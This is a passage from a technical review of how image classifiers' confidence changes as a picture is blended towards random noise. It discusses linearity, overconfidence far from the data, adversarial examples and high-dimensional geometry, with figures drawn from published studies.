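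Photographs need less clipping. If the pixel values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 4 per cent need clipping at α = −0.2 with uniform noise. The experimenter can also give the classifier the unclipped values. The formulas then hold exactly, but the inputs aren't valid images, and a trained network's response to them may be a poor guide to its response to pictures.

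The other limitation is that a stored centre may lie away from the picture. For a centre c, the distance to the blend is smallest at

α* = (c − x)·(n − x) / D²,

where the dot means multiplying the differences pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The squared distance grows with the square of (α − α*) on both sides of this point. The response along the line is therefore still a bell curve of the same width, but it is lower and has its peak at α*.

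For a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2, uniform noise, and a centre that is another photograph of equal contrast, α* is about 0.16 if the two photographs have a correlation of 0.5. The unit's response rises over the first sixth of the line because fading removes details of the picture that the centre doesn't share. If the centre is instead the same picture with one and a half times the contrast, α* is about −0.16. The response is then higher at α = −0.2 than at the picture, as it would be for a linear classifier. Extending the line to −0.5 would show the response falling beyond its peak, but would also require much more clipping.

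### The argument that networks are nearly linear

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that trained networks resemble the linear model rather than the radial one. ReLUs behave linearly over large parts of their input, and so do maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Engineers chose such units because they make training easier. On this account, a network extrapolates like a linear classifier, so its logits become more extreme the farther an input is from the training data, whereas a radial-basis network becomes less confident.

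They tested this on 10,000 noise inputs, drawing each of the 784 values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They counted an error whenever a digit classifier gave any class a probability above 50 per cent.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Softmax on weighted sums | 59.8% | 70.8% |
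| Radial-basis network | 0% | none to average |

The contrast with the radial-basis network is as large as possible. But if digit pixels range from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of the values in this noise are outside the valid range. These inputs are outside the range of noise that the interpolation test normally uses, in a region where extreme logits are more likely.

The order of the first two rows also fits the argument poorly. The softmax classifier, the only exactly linear one, made fewer errors than the maxout network and was less confident in them. The adversarial results are also mixed. The same kind of perturbation fooled a maxout network on 89.4 per cent of digits, less often than it fooled the linear classifier, but the maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was higher, at 97.6 per cent.

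Goodfellow and colleagues provided more direct evidence about shape by changing a picture of a 4 along the direction of an adversarial perturbation and along its opposite. The logits of their maxout network were visibly piecewise linear and became very large far from the digit. The network classified the picture correctly only over a short stretch of this line and gave stable wrong answers over a long one. A network with nearly linear logits can therefore produce a narrow peak of correct classification if the network is sensitive to the line's direction.

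Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, questioned the link between linearity and vulnerability. They compared logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a deep convolutional network on the same digits. For each classifier, they took 125 correctly classified digits and searched for the smallest distortion that produced a chosen wrong label. If linearity caused the vulnerability, the linear classifier should have been easier to fool, but they concluded that it seemed no more susceptible than the deep network.

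The measurements give no sign of a large disadvantage for the linear classifier, but they don't show that linearity is harmless. On a scale from 0 to 255, the adversarial distortions had an average standard deviation of 18.3 for the linear classifier and 23.0 for the deep one. This would make the linear classifier slightly easier to fool, but the values varied between images by about 11 and 9 respectively, so the difference may mean little. When weak random noise was added to the adversarial images, more of the linear classifier's images than the deep one's returned to the correct class. Under strong noise, more of the linear classifier's images kept the wrong label.

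Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large one. They argued that the weighted sum for the unaltered picture also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the sum stays constant. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99 per cent of test digits grew from 4.6 to 31 units of distance, nearly in proportion to the side of the picture, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

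They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier uses only the right half, so changing its answer requires brightening or darkening that half, which a person would also see. Its margin along a mixing line is straight, as it is for any linear classifier, so both fragile and robust classifiers can have a straight margin.

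A network can also combine the two kinds of unit. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) describes networks in which ordinary layers extract features and only the last layer uses radial-basis units. The response is local in feature space, so the curve depends on how the features change along the line in pixel space.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved part of the linearity argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They showed that if you multiply all the values of almost any input x by a factor t, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as t grows without limit.

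The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray from the origin can't return to one it has left, and it eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as t increases. The logit with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others, so the softmax confidence for its class approaches 1.

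The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and the usual forms of pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the highest rate.

The same reasoning applies to a ray that starts at a picture and passes through a noise pattern, since the ray also ends up in a single region. But it describes only what happens far beyond the noise. The theorem assumes an unbounded space, while pixel values are bounded and the interpolation test stops at α = 1. The theorem also doesn't specify which class the classifier predicts in that final region, so it gives no reason to expect a plateau for the picture's own class.

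Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, to see how far out the effect begins. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they clipped the enlarged noise to the valid range, at least 98.7 per cent of the inputs still received a confidence above 95 per cent. However, multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88 per cent of the values to the maximum, so the result is closer to a white image than to noise.

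They proved the opposite result for radial-basis networks. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest stored training example, K the number of classes and A a measure of how much the weights on the stored examples differ between classes. If

r² ≥ s² · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then the confidence in every class is within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, an input 2.6 widths from every stored example gets between 9 and 11 per cent for each class. The worked example levelled off at 12 per cent instead of 50 because its margin included a constant of −2.

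Later proposals change how a network behaves far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence to using a single set of weights and averages over many plausible sets. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that, with this averaging, confidence approaches a constant below 1, which may still be far from an even split. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the data.

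Within the valid range, training on noise is enough to change the noise end of the curve. Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks on smoothed noise made partly from random values and partly from shuffled pictures. Average confidence in the top class was 46 per cent for the digit network and 82.5 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network. They then trained networks of the same design to spread their confidence evenly across the classes on such noise, and both averages fell to 10 per cent. The error rate stayed at 8.87 per cent on CIFAR-10 pictures and rose only from 0.51 to 0.74 per cent on digits. Two networks that classify real pictures almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in confidence at α = 1.

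Even without such training, many networks lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that the more the test inputs differed from the training data, the closer predictions came to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, this answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10 per cent each for ten equally common classes.

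They traced the effect to the later layers of the networks. The weights there respond mainly to a few directions, and the signals from unfamiliar inputs align poorly with them. These signals shrink from layer to layer until the constants in the network dominate the output. Such a ReLU network stores no examples, but its curve would still fall towards 1/K on the way to noise, as a radial-basis network's does.

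This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which lets inputs grow without limit, because Kang and colleagues limit the length of inputs in their mathematical analysis. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. In a two-class problem, a noise pattern whose logits differ by 0.1 gets a confidence of 0.52. Multiplying that pattern by 100 raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

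Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial digits moved a network's predictions away from the class frequencies. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to its constant answer when the photographs were blurry, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, a classifier with a class of grainy or furry objects might mistake white noise for that class, and its confidence in the class could then stay high up to α = 1.

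## What has been measured between images and noise

Published studies have measured the score on pure noise, the score as a picture fades to a blank image, and accuracy as noise increases. No published study appears to have measured class confidence along the whole line from picture to noise for a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and relates them to one another. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers the noise end of the line for such networks, the first small step away from the picture, and the blends at which people recognise objects.

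### Answers to pure noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave classifiers random images and averaged their confidence in the top-ranked class. Their digit classifier was a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units. For small photographs, they used wide residual networks, one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For each classifier, they compared 10,000 test images with about as many noise images.

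| Training pictures | Noise | Average top-class confidence on noise | Chance that a test picture scores higher than a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 77% | 88% |

These figures are for the top class, whereas the interpolation test follows the picture's own class. If a ten-class network gives its top class 77 per cent, the other nine average 2.6 per cent each. A curve therefore ends high only if the picture's class is also the network's top class for the noise. In Borji and Lin's digit network, which labelled most white noise as "8", curves from pictures of 8s would probably end high and most others low. Someone who tested only 8s might conclude that the whole network responds in a distributed way.

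High confidence on noise is consistent with a distributed response, because a weighted sum can be large on inputs that resemble no example, but it can also be consistent with a local one. If every stored centre is too far from the noise image to respond, only the constants in the logits remain. If one of ten classes has a constant 4.5 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, its confidence is 91 per cent. But those constants would favour the same class on every noise image, so they can't explain a network that confidently puts different noise images in different classes.

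*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) compares the two kinds of response more directly. It converts an ordinary digit network into one whose units respond only within a limited region. The two networks gave identical outputs on real digits but behaved differently on images of random pixels and on digits with shuffled pixels. On EMNIST, a related collection of handwritten characters, they behaved similarly, although a retrained version rejected some of the images. Confidence on noise can therefore distinguish a local response from an extended one when confidence on real digits cannot, at least if the experimenter has built both networks.

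### Noise altered to raise a score

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, also started from random pixels, but then searched for high-scoring images. Their program stored the best image so far for each class. In each round it randomly altered some pixels of a stored image and kept the result if it scored higher than the current best for any class.

An evolutionary search was run on LeNet, a digit network with an error rate of 0.94 per cent. In fewer than 50 generations, every run found images for all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The images still looked like static. The search was much less successful with AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had images at 99 per cent or more. A different way of generating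 images, which favours symmetry and repetition, raised the median to 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations.

These figures describe the best images from a long search, whereas the interpolation test uses unselected noise patterns, so the figures do not estimate confidence at α = 1. The LeNet result is still evidence against a response that is high only near stored digits, because for every digit the search found high-scoring images that look nothing like a digit. The low median for AlexNet is consistent with either a local or a distributed response, since the search may have missed high-scoring images.

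A similar search works on CLIP, the network that matches images with text. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* started from uniform noise and adjusted the pixels until the similarity to a prompt reached 0.6, about twice the typical similarity between a natural image and a vague prompt. The search worked for "a photo of a bedroom" and also for a string of random letters. CLIP can therefore respond more strongly to adjusted noise than to a natural photograph, which would not happen if its response were local and centred on such photographs.

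### CLIP and vision transformers on noise

According to the same work, the similarity of unaltered white noise to a prompt drops from about 0.25 to about 0.17 when the prompt is long and specific instead of vague. The similarity at the noise end therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the image.

With vague prompts, CLIP similarity is 0.3 for natural images and 0.25 for white noise, but this gap doesn't give a confidence value. When CLIP serves as a classifier, a program compares the image with one prompt per class and chooses the class with the highest similarity, so only the differences between the prompts' similarities matter. Suppose one prompt is for cats and the other for dogs, and the program multiplies the similarities by 100 before applying softmax. The values below are invented to show the range of possible results.

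| Image | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.30 | 0.25 | 99.3% |
| First noise image | 0.25 | 0.22 | 95.3% |
| Second noise image | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50.0% |
| Third noise image | 0.25 | 0.28 | 4.7% |

All three noise images have the same similarity to "cat", but the confidence ranges from under 5 to over 95 per cent. The published averages are therefore consistent with a local response, a distributed one, or a baseline that every image shares whatever the prompt. Experimenters testing CLIP need to record the similarity to every prompt at every blend of image and noise.

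In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of vision transformers that learn from images without class labels. They used noise images of 448 by 448 pixels, with values drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to the valid range. Neighbouring patches of such an image are unrelated, yet the strongest components of the models' patch features formed regular patterns across the image, such as smooth waves.

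Lin and colleagues tested how much of this pattern depends on the particular noise. They gave each of eight models eight noise images and compared the average response to four of them with the average response to the other four. They then calculated the share of the response that recurs across noise images, which was small in DINO and large in DINOv2 and DINOv3. Controlled training linked the difference to the training task. Models that had to predict the features of hidden patches kept the pattern up to their last layers, while it faded in models that only had to give matching outputs for different crops of a picture.

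White noise is therefore not an empty input for these models. The directions that carry the pattern also matter on natural images. In the medium-sized DINOv3, they make up 2 per cent of all directions but hold 65 per cent of the variation between patches. When Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down, the share of pictures in which the model correctly located an object rose from 42.5 to 68.1 per cent on one standard collection. If an experiment compares features instead of classes along the line, some of the similarity between picture and noise could come from a pattern the model adds to both.

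The implications for class confidence are less clear. Lin and colleagues subtracted the average over all patches before measuring the pattern, but a classifier that averages the patch features would use only that average. The result is therefore consistent with both a local and a distributed response. Connecting it to a confidence curve would require a new measurement with a classifier on top of the features.

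Near the image end of the line, Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to images and measured how far DINOv2's features moved, in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. Uniform noise at full strength has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the mixing line contains this much noise at α = 0.014. They treat an unusually large movement as one sign that an AI system generated the picture. If they are right, the first part of a feature curve depends partly on where the picture came from, and experimenters shouldn't mix photographs with generated images. A slope over such a short distance is consistent with both local and distributed responses.

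### Class scores as a picture fades

Research on integrated gradients provides the most detailed measurements along straight lines, but these lines end in a blank image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wrote that a noise image signifies the absence of objects just as a black one does, but they preferred black because it may show edges more cleanly. They also advised developers to check that the end image has a class score near zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the end image by that property. A noise image that a classifier scores at 91 per cent for some digit fails the check for that digit.

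The long plateaus on these lines, described above for 90 per cent of the logit's rise, still appear at a stricter threshold. Miglani and colleagues recorded the mixing fraction at which the logit first reached 99 per cent of its rise from the blank image. It averaged 0.51 for Inception-v3, 0.39 for ResNet-50 and 0.24 for VGG-19. Fading a photograph halfway to plain grey therefore typically lowered Inception-v3's logit by about 1 per cent of the rise.

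Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) also found plateaus in confidence for images whose final confidence was well below 1, where softmax flattens the curve less. They suggested that the flattening appears only after a network has learned the features of a class well, when its inputs lie far from the decision boundary. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine several kinds of input, scores evidence with the logit so that softmax saturation doesn't hide informative inputs.

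Miglani and colleagues' other measurements show that the pixels still have strong effects on the plateau. In integrated gradients, the pixels' contributions add up to the change in the logit, and the plateau accounts for about 10 per cent of the logit's rise. But the overall size of the contributions, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, was 2.5 times larger on the plateau than on the steep part of the line for Inception-v3, 1.8 times larger for ResNet-50 and 1.7 times larger for VGG-19. Large positive and negative contributions on the plateau must therefore nearly cancel.

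Neither of the simple models from the previous section predicts this. In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its change in brightness, so the pattern of contributions is the same on every part of the line. A single radial unit centred on the picture also gives the same pattern everywhere, because each contribution is proportional to the square of that pixel's change. In both models, the ratio of the flat part to the steep part would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, instead of 1.7 to 2.5. The two patterns would also have a cosine similarity of 1, but Miglani and colleagues measured 0.26 for Inception-v3, 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for VGG-19.

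The plateau alone is consistent with either a wide local response or a distributed one, but the contributions rule out the simplest version of each. A distributed response would need sensitivities that change along the line, as they can in a ReLU network, and a local one would need several overlapping centres whose effects partly cancel.

### Accuracy as noise increases

Researchers who compare networks with people usually record accuracy instead of confidence. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports how accurately three networks and five people sorted pictures into 16 categories as uniform noise increased.

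| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |

The width is the most that the noise can add to or subtract from a pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, uniform noise differs from mid-grey by at most 0.5, so a width of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.2 on the control path that adds noise to an unfaded picture. The networks lost between 46 and 51 percentage points over this distance, and people lost about 5.

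At noise widths of 0.6 and above, which is more noise than the mixing line ever contains, AlexNet and GoogLeNet put practically every picture in the category "bottle". People still spread their answers fairly evenly. The categories the networks chose most often differed between networks and between experiments, and did not simply follow the category frequencies in the training data. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, reported that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to approach those frequencies. Because of the bias towards "bottle", the curve for a bottle could fall at first and then recover at high noise levels, even if the network had detected nothing of the bottle.

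*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) extended the comparison to ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, with five or six people in most of its twelve experiments. One experiment used eight levels of uniform noise, and another reduced contrast in steps from 100 to 1 per cent. These two experiments match the interpolation test's two controls, so they show the effects of noise and fading separately but not together.

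A narrow local response predicts a fast drop in accuracy, but so does a weighted sum over features if its weights are large on fine detail, where white noise is strongest. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that standard networks are unusually susceptible to white noise and less impaired by noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. This helps separate the two explanations. A radial unit centred on the picture responds only to the distance from it, so two kinds of noise that move the picture equally far should reduce the unit's response equally. A difference at equal distance fits the weighted sum better, though it could still fit a response that is local in the features of a late layer, since the two kinds of noise may move those features by different amounts.

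*Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (September 2025) reports the closest human counterpart to the full mixing line. Its blends range from pure Gaussian noise at a signal ratio of 0 to a clear picture at 1, so the ratio corresponds to 1 − α. Over four sessions, people watched pictures emerge from noise, pressed a key when they felt confident, and chose one of 16 categories. They then painted over the parts of the noisy image that had informed their choice. The training set had 800 photographs, which the study's networks also used.

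The experimenters also measured the lowest signal ratio at which each person reliably identified new pictures, before and after training. The key press and this threshold each mark one point on the line. A single point can't distinguish a steady rise in confidence from a sudden jump, because both can reach the same level at the same blend.

### Confidence that changes while accuracy stays the same

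Accuracy curves are a poor substitute for confidence curves, even when the experimenter has thousands of images. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, showed that accuracy and confidence can diverge. They tested VGG-19, ResNet-50 and a small four-layer network on three tasks, each of which required deciding whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. They trained 25 copies of each network on 10,000 images and tested them on 1,000 images at each of three levels of what they call stimulus energy.

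Shekhar and Rahnev tested three networks on three tasks. On each task, a higher energy level made the judgement easier in one way and harder in another. In one, they raised both the contrast of a striped patch and the strength of the noise over it, choosing the amounts so that average accuracy stayed near 70 per cent. Confidence still rose with energy in all three networks and all three tasks, and in most cases it averaged above 90 per cent. The effect remained after they corrected the networks' general overconfidence. Earlier experiments had found the same separation between confidence and accuracy in people for two of the tasks. The third task was new and had no human data.

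The cause was in the last layer, where higher energy moved the average outputs for the two answers further apart and increased their spread. Suppose an output of 1 means "clockwise" with 73 per cent confidence. Tripling every output raises this to 95 per cent, but no output changes sign, so every answer stays the same. Psychologists have often explained the human effect by assuming that people ignore evidence against their choice. The networks have no such rule, so Shekhar and Rahnev questioned whether the explanation is necessary.

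Two versions of the interpolation test differ in the same way. The constant-variance path keeps the straight line's ratio of image to noise but makes both 1.41 times stronger at the midpoint. If a network reacts as these did, it will be more confident on that path even where it is no more accurate. A longer plateau there would be consistent with either a local or a distributed response, because multiplying the outputs stretches the confidence curve in both cases.

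### How training on noise changes the curve

A network's designers can shape its curve by choosing how to label noise. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a "random-noise" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained it on twelve selections of the training pictures, with and without five times as many uniform noise images, and averaged 50 runs for each. Adding the noise images raised average accuracy on real pictures for 11 of the 12 selections. For one of the small selections, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points from 27 per cent. For the large ones, the gain was usually around 1 point or less.

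Adding a noise class hardly changed the network's confidence in correctly classified pictures. For one large selection, confidence was 92.67 per cent without the noise class and 92.43 per cent with it. The network with the noise class misclassified only 0.22 of every 10,000 test pictures as noise. The two networks would therefore start with almost the same confidence at α = 0. At α = 1, the network with the noise class should assign nearly all its confidence to that class, if it has learned to recognise such noise.

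Fan and Yezzi did not measure the blends between image and noise. They argue that the noise images push each class's boundaries inwards. If so, the image's class would lose its lead earlier on the line, and the curve would look more local. The added label would cause this, so an early fall in such a network is consistent with either a distributed or a local response.

A separate class for unrecognisable images may not protect a network against images found by search. Nguyen and colleagues gave their fooling images their own class and retrained the digit network, but a new search still found images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. So a classifier's score can fall to zero as an image is interpolated towards random noise, while other unrecognisable images still score high.

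Training on noisy pictures that keep their original labels has the opposite effect. Jang and colleagues found that networks trained this way matched human performance better. The networks also predicted how much noise people could tolerate in each picture, and corresponded better to people's brain activity. Their tolerance came from training on the same task used in the interpolation test. If a network has been trained to answer "cat" for blends up to α = 0.6, a plateau of that length shows that the training worked. The plateau is consistent with a distributed response, but also with a local one whose units have become wider or whose stored examples include noisy pictures.

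Training can also change the classifier's confidence at the image end. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that standard networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a confidence of 95 per cent or more, while networks that resist adversarial perturbations give them 60 to 70 per cent. A curve that starts at 65 per cent is already below the 90 per cent level from which the experimenter measures the width of the fall. For such networks, the margin (the distance over which confidence loses a fixed share of its starting value) allows a fairer comparison.

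## What one line misses in a space of thousands of dimensions

A response curve covers a single line through input space. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and a 224 by 224 image, a common size for photo classifiers, can change in 150,528. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that affects a given margin most, so a line to noise can run a long way without crossing a decision boundary that is very close to the image.

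### Why a random direction barely moves a score

The gradient of the margin points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest. For a linear classifier, a step of length t in any direction changes the margin by

change = t × (length of the gradient) × overlap,

where the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

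If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, the overlap between the gradient and a random arrow of length 1 is the arrow's first coordinate. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d. With 3,072 pixel values, this is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

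If the boundary is a distance r away in the worst direction, its distance in any other direction is r divided by that direction's overlap with the worst one. This is typically √d × r, where √d is about 55 for an image with 3,072 pixel values and 388 for one with 150,528.

Individual lines vary widely around this value. The overlap follows a bell curve centred on zero, so for 3,072 pixel values the factor is below 34 for a tenth of random lines, above 82 for half of them and above 440 for a tenth. These figures include crossings in either direction along the line, but the interpolation test moves only towards the noise, and half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary.

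### Fading has a direction of its own

The mixing line combines noise, which points in a new random direction for every pattern, with fading, which always points from the picture to plain grey. The fading direction need not be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, because a classifier has learned to respond to what the picture contains.

Fully fading a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it 11.1 units. Full uniform noise moves it 16.0 units, but in a random direction. The noise's component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.29, whatever the number of pixels.

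Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is 0.5 units from the picture in the worst direction. If noise is added without fading the picture, only about 4 per cent of lines cross the boundary by α = 1. If the fading has an overlap of 0.1 with the worst direction, fading alone moves the image 1.1 units towards the boundary. The class then changes at a median of α = 0.45 on the mixing line, and between 0.36 and 0.61 on about two-thirds of lines. It also changes at 0.45 on the control line to plain grey.

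### The theorem for curved boundaries

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved a result that covers both, along with the cases in between. They choose m random directions and find the smallest combination of them that changes the class. Its length is about √(d/m) × r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Setting m = 1 gives the random line, and m = d gives the adversarial perturbation.

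For a single line, the guarantee is loose even if the classifier is linear. With two classes, the formulas give a probability of at least 70 per cent that the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times √d × r. When m is at least 250, the corresponding range is within about 15 per cent of √(d/m) × r.

Curved boundaries need an extra condition. A boundary that bends like a sphere of radius R departs from a flat one by about t²/(2R) at a distance t. In d dimensions, a random line reaches the boundary at a t of about √d × r, where r is the shortest distance to the boundary, so the departure there is about d × r²/(2R). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than d × r/2. For a random subspace of m dimensions, the theorem requires R to be at least 5d/m times r, and more when m is small. For one line and 3,072 pixel values, R must be over 15,000 times r.

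Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured length by √(d/m) × r, so a perfect prediction would give 1, and the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. But the smallest m they tested was a hundredth of d, about 31 directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for large photographs, so the close agreement doesn't extend to single lines. Plots of the boundary along random directions looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met.

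The type of noise changes the factor. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for Gaussian noise the distance depends on how much of the noise's variance lies along the gradient. White noise puts 1/d of its variance in every direction, which gives a factor of √d. If correlated noise put 20 per cent of its variance along the gradient, the factor would be 1/√0.2, or 2.2. Phase-scrambled noise concentrates its variance in coarse patterns, so if the classifier relies on those patterns, it can reach a boundary much sooner than white noise of equal length. Franceschi and colleagues extended their results to boundaries that lie between two parallel planes near the picture, so the boundary can have kinks, as a ReLU network's does.

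### Stable to noise and easy to fool

The √d factor explains how a classifier can tolerate a large amount of random noise and still fail after a tiny chosen change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how rarely random noise would reveal the problem. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance r, and that the experimenter draws perturbations evenly from a ball of radius R around the picture. The chance that one of them changes the class is at most

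½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

With 3,072 pixel values and a ball five times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about 3 in 10²⁸. With a ball ten times as wide as that distance, it is about one in ten million.

They also trained networks to separate pairs of classes and searched for an adversarial perturbation of each picture. For pictures that had one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long and checked whether any changed the class.

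| Test pictures | Pictures with an adversarial perturbation | Fooled by noise up to 5 times as long | Fooled by noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion items | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| Large photographs, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| Large photographs, VGG-19 | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

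The large photographs have the most pixels and are the hardest to misclassify with noise, as the theory predicts. But the CIFAR-10 figures are far above the bound. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 perturbations ten times as long as the estimated distance to it should succeed for at most 0.02 per cent of pictures, but they succeeded for 41 per cent. Real boundaries may bend towards the pictures, or the search may have overestimated how far away the boundaries are. If the true distance were half the estimate, about five of the 2,000 perturbations would cross a flat boundary, so a modest error could explain the gap.

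Sutton and colleagues conclude that when classifiers are tested with noise, even a small margin between the data and the boundary can keep a random search from finding adversarial perturbations. They also describe a case without this effect, in which typical pictures lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, so random noise keeps a constant chance of changing the class.

High dimension doesn't guarantee a plateau on the mixing line, though. The exponential bound assumes noise of fixed total length. The interpolation test instead fixes the noise per pixel, so the total length grows with √d, as Sutton and colleagues note for such perturbations. This growth cancels the shrinking overlap between the noise and the gradient, so the component along the gradient stays at 0.29 for pictures of any size.

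### Searching several directions at once

As the search covers more directions, the length of the smallest successful perturbation quickly approaches r. The table gives this length as a multiple of r, √(d/m).

| Random directions searched together | 3,072 pixel values | 150,528 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 388 |
| 10 | 18 | 123 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 12 |

Searching ten directions together covers more than testing ten lines one after another, because the search also includes every combination of the ten and picks the best one. Fawzi and colleagues used this to hide text in a photograph. They allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different sizes and positions, which gave about one direction for every 228 pixel values. The resulting perturbation changed the predicted class but was too faint to see.

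### Curved and flat directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, chose their lines by measuring how the classifier's decision boundary curves. For each class, they moved pictures of other classes to the nearest point on its boundary, measured the curvature there and averaged it over the pictures. This ordered the directions from the most curved to the flattest. They then added each direction to pictures in growing amounts, positive and negative, and plotted the logits.

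Along the most positively curved directions, the logit of the target class rose on both sides until it overtook the others. Adding or subtracting the pattern for one of these directions changed the classifier's label from bird to frog. Along the most negatively curved directions, moving either way took images out of the target class. Along the flattest directions, the logits hardly changed over a wide range.

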